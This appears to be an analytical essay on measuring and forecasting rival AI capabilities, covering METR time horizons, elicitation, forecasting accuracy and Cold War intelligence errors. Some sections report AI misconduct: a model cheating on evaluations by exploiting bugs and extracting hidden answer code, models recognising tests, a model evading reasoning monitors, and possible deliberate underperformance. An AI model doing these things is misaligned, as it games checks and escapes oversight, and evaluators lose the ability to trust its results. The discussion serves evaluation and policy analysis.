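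Better elicitation therefore nearly tripled one model's score and multiplied another's by 1.6. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize measured the second increase itself. The effect may differ in size on other tests, since forgetting hurts performance more in a long game than on a short question. The 7.8% matters most for an agency holding stolen scores, because it badly understated the model's ability and the developer found out why only by investigating a result that looked wrong. An agency with the weights and good engineers might find abilities that the rival had missed.

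### Counting cheats

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR usually pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

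In June 2026, METR tried to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do (METR, 2026). The model often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbade. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. This method gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remained on the longest tasks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

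Time horizons had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours equals more than ten months of progress. Even under the strictest rule, the interval from 5 to 40 hours covers three doublings, or about a year. A government could not use this measurement to tell a four-month lead from an eight-month one.

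No rule for scoring attempts that cheat is right for every purpose. Such an attempt gives no evidence about whether the model could have done the task honestly. An employer who wants working software should count it as a failure, but a security agency might care more about the skill the model showed in finding the bug it exploited.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's estimate comes from a curve much like the one CAISI uses to score models. The chance that a model completes a task is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), so a model with *h* at 12 hours and β at 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

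The method works only if the model fails some tasks. If a model completed every task, any increase in *h* would improve the fit and the formula would give no finite answer. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

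Small choices can change estimates a great deal near that limit. In March, METR (2026) examined how such choices affected its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, which was just under 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, a difference equal to about three months of progress. Almost all the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the result simply shows how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

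Failing easy tasks can also raise a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so it drops to 50% at a longer length.

AISI ran out of hard tasks even faster. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. The success rate shows that Sol did worse than the two newer models, but it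 can't show which of those two is the better hacker.

### Mistakes in the tests

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Zero Energy was also misconfigured, which gave the models more initial access to the network's internal systems than the institute had intended. The models still had no login details, but their success is evidence about an attacker who already has some internal access.

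Nobody knows exactly how long METR's tasks take a person. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between about a third of the task's true length and three times it. Where nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall between a quarter of the true length and four times it. The tasks that look longest are probably the ones METR has overestimated most. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR considers anything from no reduction to 60% possible.

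*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses the same data. METR's calculation uses only successful human attempts. Including the failed ones raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas METR's correction lowers them. If the human times are all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon moves by a factor of 2.3, up or down.

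Errors of this kind affect comparisons between models less than absolute figures, because they shift both models' horizons in the same direction. ErnestScribbler found that the rate of progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An agency could therefore be more confident about how a stolen model ranks against its own country's models than about how long a task any of them can finish.

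### Models that recognise a test

Some models show signs of recognising they are being tested. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Testers use a model's behaviour during a test to predict its behaviour elsewhere. If the model can tell a test from ordinary use, its score may be higher or lower than its ordinary performance, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. Running the same test a thousand more times doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how the model behaves when tested, much as a million coin flips in the wrong place revealed nothing about Young's hidden bit.

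Evaluators can look for other evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. That check works only while the written reasoning is a good guide to what the model is doing, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. Logs stolen by a spy would also help, since they record the model's ordinary work, but they would contain little about tasks that the rival's staff never gave it.

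### Why a score is a minimum

A model that completes a task can evidently do it. When it fails, either the task is beyond the model or the testers used the wrong set-up. Testers can't try every set-up, so their best result is at most the model's true capability. More attempts can raise that best result but never lower it. According to Engadget, AISI believes the capabilities of the models it tested on Zero Energy "likely exceed what we have shared".

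The minimum holds only if the success was genuine, which is why cheating and misconfigured networks matter. It also covers only the kind of task in the test. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work in November 2026 and that none met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI and Google data that test results greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can complete. A high score on tidy software problems may therefore overstate a rival's gain in productivity. It may also understate what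 the rival's model could do on those problems with a better harness.

To put an upper bound on what a model can do, evaluators need a reason to believe that no set-up would get it to do more. For example, a model can't state a random password that appeared in neither its training data nor its input. There is no such proof for skills such as programming or planning an attack, so evaluators usually argue from similarity. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous. It found no important change in the new model's design or training incentives, measured a time horizon between 75 and 350 minutes, and concluded that this model was low-risk too.

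When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it set aside its own time-horizon figures and used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This inference is sensible, but it is least reliable when a developer has found something new, which is when a rival government would most want an upper bound on the model's capabilities.

Such arguments depend on information from the developer. For GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of questions meant to show that the test results weren't misleading. A competitor would have no reason to answer one honestly. The perfect spy would know the training recipe and could check for major changes, which is an advantage over outside testers. But even with full access, a developer's own argument may be weak. In May 2026, METR reviewed the automated-research section of a risk report Anthropic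 had written with full access to its own models, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

### What more money buys

Most of these problems seem to come from having too few tasks, testers and weeks. Spending has improved the tests. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which gave much tighter confidence intervals for recent models. In March it corrected a calculation error that had inflated recent models' time horizons by as much as a quarter. In November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update that added far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new suite, GPT-6 Astra could finish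 tasks that take a person about a working week.

With more staff, fewer models would also go untested. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and its list of recent models without a time horizon has included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Money can also pay for more people to attempt each task, which makes estimates of how long the task takes a human more accurate. Timing three people on each of twenty 160-hour tasks would take 9,600 hours of skilled work. At $150 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, a small sum for an intelligence agency.

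The shortage of hard tasks recurs with each generation of models because tests take time to build. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 2.4-fold during the five months that a test like Zero Energy takes to prepare. Designers therefore have to write tasks well beyond the ability of the models they can study. A test that turns out too easy or too hard can't rank new models, because they all pass or all fail.

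Longer tasks are also harder to mark. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a research plan is good. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff had to score the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

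Elicitation also has to be redone for each new model, because the settings that suited the last one may hold back the next. METR tries each new model on a small practice set, chooses a harness and corrects spurious failures before the main test. Experienced engineers do this faster, and a government that trains its own models will have more of them. But neither its engineers nor the rival's can know which untried set-up would have worked better.

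Larger testing budgets help least with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model may still recognise a longer or better-marked test, and a more capable model may be better at doing so. Evaluators can check test results against evidence from ordinary use, but the agency in the thought experiment would have no such evidence, because it would run its copy in its own laboratory, with no customers or staff using it for other work.

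## Which parts of AI progress can better forecasting not predict?

Even a perfect measurement of a rival's best model would show a government only where the rival stands today. Export controls, military budgets and new data centres take years to have an effect, so the government also needs to know where the rival will be by then. Some features of AI progress follow steady trends, which an analyst can extend for a few months with fair success. Forecasters have done much worse at predicting when AI will cross particular thresholds and how people will use a new ability, and nobody can say in advance which untried training method will work.

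### Trends that hold for a while

Compute is among the easier things to forecast, because companies have to order chips and arrange power long before a data centre opens. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes a study that extended the trends in training compute, power and data to 2030 and found that each possible bottleneck could probably be overcome. The range of projections is still wide, with the International Energy Agency expecting large data centres worldwide to have between 62 and 108 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. An estimate for a single rival would be even less certain, because it also depends on export rules and smuggling.

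The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024. It combines many tests, so one surprising result hardly moves it. Extending a trend like this predicts well over short spans, because even a large change of pace takes time to add up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. A forecast that extended the old trend from that April would have been 3.5 points too low after six months, which is no more than the uncertainty around some models' scores. After two years it would have been 14 points too low, or nearly a year of progress at the new pace.

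People can also forecast the results of individual tests a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, predicted results for the end of 2025.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
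| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

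The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but missed by 20 percentage points on Cybench. Many respondents had assumed that developers would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Anyone who forecasts a rival's published results must also guess what the rival will disclose.

The largest error was about how much people would use AI. Revenue was almost twice the forecast, even though the respondents expected faster AI progress than most people do. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct one, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would still have given at most $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high that year, which it did. This is weak evidence by itself, because events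 with a 30% chance happen often, but respondents also wrote that they doubted models could give non-experts much help. Epoch AI suspects that people forecast real-world effects badly partly because they have less data on them. If so, governments could reduce some of this error by collecting more data.

### Three forecasts from the same measurements

A forecast can depend heavily on the starting year chosen for the trend, and the data don't settle that choice. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 320 minutes. METR also calculated how quickly the best models' horizons had been doubling, and got a different answer for each starting year. If the horizon doubles every *D* days, it will be 320 × 2^(*t*/*D*) minutes after *t* days.

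| Models counted | Doubling time | Forecast after one year | Forecast after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |

All three rows include the models released since 2024, so the three forecasts share those measurements. A short window captures the recent pace but includes few models, while a long window includes more models but also covers years when developers trained them differently. The fastest forecast is nearly five times the slowest after one year and 23 times the slowest after two.

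METR's later results allow a rough check of these forecasts. GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months after Opus 4.5, when the three rates would have given about 14, 23 and 45 hours. It managed about 40 hours on METR's new tasks. The slowest trend, which used the most data, gave the least accurate forecast.

The starting point was also uncertain, with METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 running from 170 to 729 minutes. The low end and the slowest doubling give 10 hours after a year, while the high end and the fastest doubling give 211 hours. METR's March correction probably lowered the starting point. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the error had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, and that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, the forecasts for a year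 later fall to 15, 30 and 74 hours. They should fall a little further, because raising the weak models' horizons and lowering the strong ones' also makes past growth look slower.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. More long tasks would shrink that disagreement, but an analyst still wouldn't know whether progress in the next year will resemble 2025 or the average since 2019. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, complains that readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support.

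The choice between the windows depends on why progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares trend curves by how well they predict data they were not fitted to. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models like those OpenAI announced in autumn 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, reads METR's data as tenfold growth a year, up from threefold before 2024. It expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizeable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct solutions. The argument is plausible because a company can make that shift in compute only once, but it assumes that no other method keeps up the faster pace. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* doubts that progress sped up at all. Developers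 train models with benchmarks in mind, so two measures could rise together because of a shared flaw in measurement.

The data also can't show where a trend will end. METR fits an exponential curve because it has seen no slowdown. It avoids an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because small differences in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The formula for an S-shaped curve is *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))), where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the growth rate and *m* the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before *m*, the curve is almost exactly *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *m*)), so multiplying *K* by ten and moving *m* later by (ln 10)/*r* leaves this early part almost unchanged. If horizons double every four months, the shift is about 13 months. A trend that levels off at 100 hours therefore looks the same as one that levels off at 1,000 hours about a year later, until the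 horizon nears 100 hours.

### How forecasters have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the result AI achieved on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and experts had given it 21.4%. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

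These forecasters underestimated progress in AI, but not in technology generally. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 0.01 million. Raising their expectations for all technologies would have improved their AI forecasts and worsened the others.

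The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because, according to a comment on the institute's post, the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

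The panel also raised its forecast for METR's 80% time horizon. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Professional evaluators also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The long-run trend had implied a best 50% horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but METR added Opus 4.6 to its list in February at about 12 hours.

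Predictions of single events have fared no better. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes predictions for the following year and later grades them. Its *Predictions* lists 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses among 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024. Of ten made in 2025, two were hits. The review deliberately picks unusual events, so this is not a fair test of ordinary forecasting, but the breakthroughs a government wants warning of are also unusual events.

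Long-range dates for AI milestones are of little use as forecasts. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so most of that 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

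Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, also move in ways that measured progress doesn't explain. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, even though time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months of that year. In 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again. Officials' expectations have changed even more sharply. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and that they now expected it the next year. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts,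 using a stricter definition, still gave 2050 as their median in 2026.

### What training, crowds and AI forecasters add

Training helps a little. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of instruction in reasoning with probabilities made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate in a four-year geopolitical tournament. Combining forecasts helps more. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But the median still did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend, and individual forecasters were less accurate than that extrapolation.

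Averaging forecasts from a larger panel reduces the effect of disagreement between experts, but does little about each expert's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement accounted for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts and individual uncertainty for the other half.

AI systems can now forecast too, and can answer thousands of questions cheaply. On ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, the median member of the public fell from second place to 22nd in the year to October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The best forecasters remained ahead. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample, and still placed superforecasters above it. A Brier score is the average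 squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared models with people on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models seemed to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

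AI forecasters still trailed professionals in 2026. On a Metaculus leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 19.5, while the baselines were apparently 22.4 for the site's community and 36 for its professionals. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a tournament from January to May 2026 in which 173 automated forecasters competed on 297 questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of the questions and beat the ten best bots. Despite its title, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts AI close to the Metaculus community in May 2026 but far from the professionals. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment disputes reports that AI will soon overtake superforecasters, but the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

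AI may well become better than the best humans at forecasting questions like these. A typical question in the spring tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the answer was known within months. Doing well on such questions doesn't show who is right about the next decade. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later.

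### Can anyone predict a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument that forecasting has a limit in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He wrote that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict that growth, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the part of history that depends on new knowledge. Popper applied the argument to calculating machines as well as to scientists. By the same reasoning, an AI forecaster that correctly described next year's training method and explained why it works would have invented the method this year.

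Popper's argument is sound about the content of a discovery, but it allows forecasts of the pace of progress. Researchers make many small improvements, and a trend line can average over them without anyone knowing what they are. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. Trend forecasts fail when a discovery is large enough to change the trend, as reasoning models apparently did in 2024. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* lists question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics among the abilities that matter in 2025, and notes that none of them appears in its table of earlier capabilities. A forecaster who extended that table would have predicted improvements in the earlier capabilities and missed the new ones.

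Popper's argument also applies less to a follower than to a leader. If a rival is six months behind, much of what it will learn in the next six months is already known to someone, so an analyst in the leading country can describe it. The rival may still take a different route, and once it catches up, its discoveries become as hard to predict as the leader's.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

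A published forecast can also cause people to act in ways that make it false. Suppose a government will slow its own AI projects only if analysts forecast that its lead will be more than six months. If it slows down, its lead will shrink to three months, and if it carries on, its lead will grow to nine. Any forecast above six months will then result in a lead of three months, and any other forecast will result in a lead of nine, so every forecast the analysts could publish would be wrong.

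Such traps arise only when the government reacts abruptly. If it adjusted gradually, and the lead ended up at nine months minus half the forecast, a forecast of six months would come true. The analysts can also avoid the trap by making two conditional forecasts, a lead of three months with a slowdown and nine without, which is more useful to the government. This argument therefore sets no absolute limit on knowledge, but it means analysts have to predict reactions, including the rival's, which may be harder than predicting the technology. For instance, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips in 2026, which made earlier estimates of China's lag less reliable if they had ignored that possibility.

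### Too few cases

Forecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened before, but there are almost no past cases of changes in the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's index covers about four years up to the end of 2025 and shows one clear change of pace, in 2024. If such changes occur randomly and independently, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from one in about 160 years to seven in five years. The chance of another change in a given year could therefore be anywhere from below 1% to 75%.

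An analyst can enlarge the sample by adding other technologies, but then has to decide which ones resemble AI, and the tournament's errors on hydrogen and on AI ran in opposite directions. More cases will accumulate with time, so this uncertainty is partly reducible, but not before a government has to decide, and spending more on analysis won't make them arrive sooner. Comparisons between rivals also suffer from small samples. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025, and warns against using those tasks to compare the United States with China.

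### Acting on a probability

A government doesn't always need to know when an AI advance will arrive. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss exceeds 10%, so estimates of 20% and 60% lead to the same decision, and spending money to choose between them is a waste. Similarly, Negele and colleagues judge that AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, and conclude that this is enough for Europe to start planning.

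A rough probability is enough for many decisions, but only if it is reliable. Suppose a government had decided in 2022 to prepare for AI with Olympiad-level mathematics if the chance of its arriving by 2025 exceeded 10%. The government would not have prepared, because superforecasters and experts both put the chance below 10%, yet AI reached that level by 2025. A rough probability also does not help when it is close to the threshold for acting, or when a plan works only if the rival gets the capability after a certain month.

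### What building teaches

A government that doubts its forecasts might spend money on its own AI instead of on better forecasts. It would learn whether a method works and roughly what it costs, but much less about whether the rival has the method too.

Suppose analysts think a new training method has a 30% chance of working and that, if it works, there is a 40% chance the rival has already found it. They would then put the chance that the rival has it at 12%. The government tries the method itself, with a 70% chance of success if the method works. Success raises the 12% to 40%. Failure lowers it to under 5%, because the method probably doesn't work, although the team may have missed something. To refine the 40%, the government would need evidence about the rival, because more spending on the method can't change it.

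The compute used in the government's own run can provide some evidence of whether a rival could have done the same. If the method needs ten times the compute that the rival could gather in a year, the rival can't have used the same method, though it could have found one that needs less. Moonshot AI matched Grok 4's score with about 86 times less estimated compute, so xAI's compute use would have been a poor guide to what Moonshot needed. A government success that took little compute is more worrying than one that took a lot, because many more organisations could have done the same.

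Building a new kind of system can also inform rivals. Once a company releases it, everyone else knows the approach is possible and no longer has to wonder whether to try it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and DeepSeek released one of its own four months later. OpenAI's release gave DeepSeek, for free, a reason to expect success before it had any results.

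## Would more intelligence have prevented past technological surprises?

American agencies misjudged rivals' technology long before DeepSeek's reasoning model startled Washington in January 2025. In the 1940s they expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, in the 1950s they overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, and for most of the 1970s and 1980s they missed the bulk of a Soviet biological weapons programme. More spies, satellites or analysts would have helped in some of these cases and done little in others.

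In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a 2026 paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin call a technological surprise strategic if it unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters an important domain and forces a major response. A new technology can surprise people by existing at all or by arriving early. A familiar one can surprise them if someone finds a new use for it or combines it with something else, if it spreads unusually fast, or if its side effects appear decades later. Langan Riekhof and Lin think research is now so open that new uses are a bigger risk than new inventions.

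They also point out that whether a surprise counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers react. Historians therefore tend to study surprises that caused alarm, while forecasts that came true seldom lead to an inquiry. Famous cases can show how estimates go wrong, but not how often they do.

### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1949

In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

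Langan Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum for their statement that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated, but the memorandum doesn't support that figure. The test came about ten months before the earliest date in the memorandum and just under four years before the most probable one. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019) puts the error at one to four years, which fits the memorandum's dates.

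The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb got worse as analysts worked on them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005), a history in the CIA's own journal, reports that in October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 it doubted that the Soviets could have one before 1953. After the Soviet test in August 1949, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from the early end of the forecast range, which his own memorandum had called a remote possibility.

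Most of the information the CIA lacked existed but was kept secret. Its analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the wartime American bomb project, based their forecasts on pre-war geological surveys of Soviet uranium. But by 1946 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

The agency did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. Within weeks it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Factories use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and no other industry needed it in that quantity. Shipping papers then showed rail cars of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

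Analysts calculated from the calcium that the Soviets could be producing as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They estimated from geological data that the country had only about 2,700 tons of uranium, which would have run out in under four years at that rate, so they concluded that the Soviet project could not be that large. Steury finds it incredible that they paid so little attention to a source who had excellent access and whose production figures matched wartime aerial photographs.

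The CIA's June 1947 report included a worst-case date for a Soviet bomb. The agency believed that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, like the one the United States first ran in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first test in July 1945, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit". But the first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946. Counting from then gives July 1949, a month before the actual Soviet test.

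The match is partly luck. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide because the Soviets had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Those advantages seem to have roughly offset the Soviets' poorer ore. Still, if the agency had known one secret date, its worst-case estimate would have been almost exactly right.

In 1947, part of the answer to when the Soviet atomic bomb would be ready was unknown even to the Soviets. According to the CIA's memorandum, "the highest Soviet authority" was seriously disturbed that summer by the lack of progress. If Stalin himself was worried, a perfect spy in his office could have reported a target date but not when the bomb would be ready.

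The agency also gave the subject little attention. Steury counts about 80 estimates by the responsible office between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to Soviet atomic energy. Meanwhile the Air Force paid for a detection system to answer a narrower question, whether a test had taken place, and got a quick answer. The historian Burr (2009) describes how a weather plane with special filters picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, five days after the explosion. It set off the system's 112th alert, after 111 false alarms from natural causes. On 20 September, while scientists elsewhere in the government were confirming the result, the CIA office issued a paper that repeated mid-1953 as the most probable date.

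### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American agencies then made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, which could reach the United States, and weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing such missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that stayed secret until 2011, reports that in June 1959 the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact.

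Nobody in the West had seen a Soviet missile base, so in their joint estimate of February 1960 the agencies calculated the number of launchers from assumptions about industry. They assumed the output of one missile factory for the low end and two factories for the high end. The Air Force wanted higher figures for later years because it believed Soviet leaders were seeking decisive military superiority.

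Six months later the agencies still could not identify a single operational launch site. Their August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, nonetheless gave three projections of how many launchers the Soviets would have in mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured 200, the CIA's director 400 and the Air Force 700. They all had the same evidence, so the differences came from what each believed about Soviet aims.

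More analysts would not have settled the argument. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, told the agency's director, Allen Dulles, that the equivalent of 10 to 12 people were working full time on where the missiles were. He thought that doubling or tripling the effort would probably make no material difference for a year or two. His judgement deserves some weight because office heads seldom turn down extra staff.

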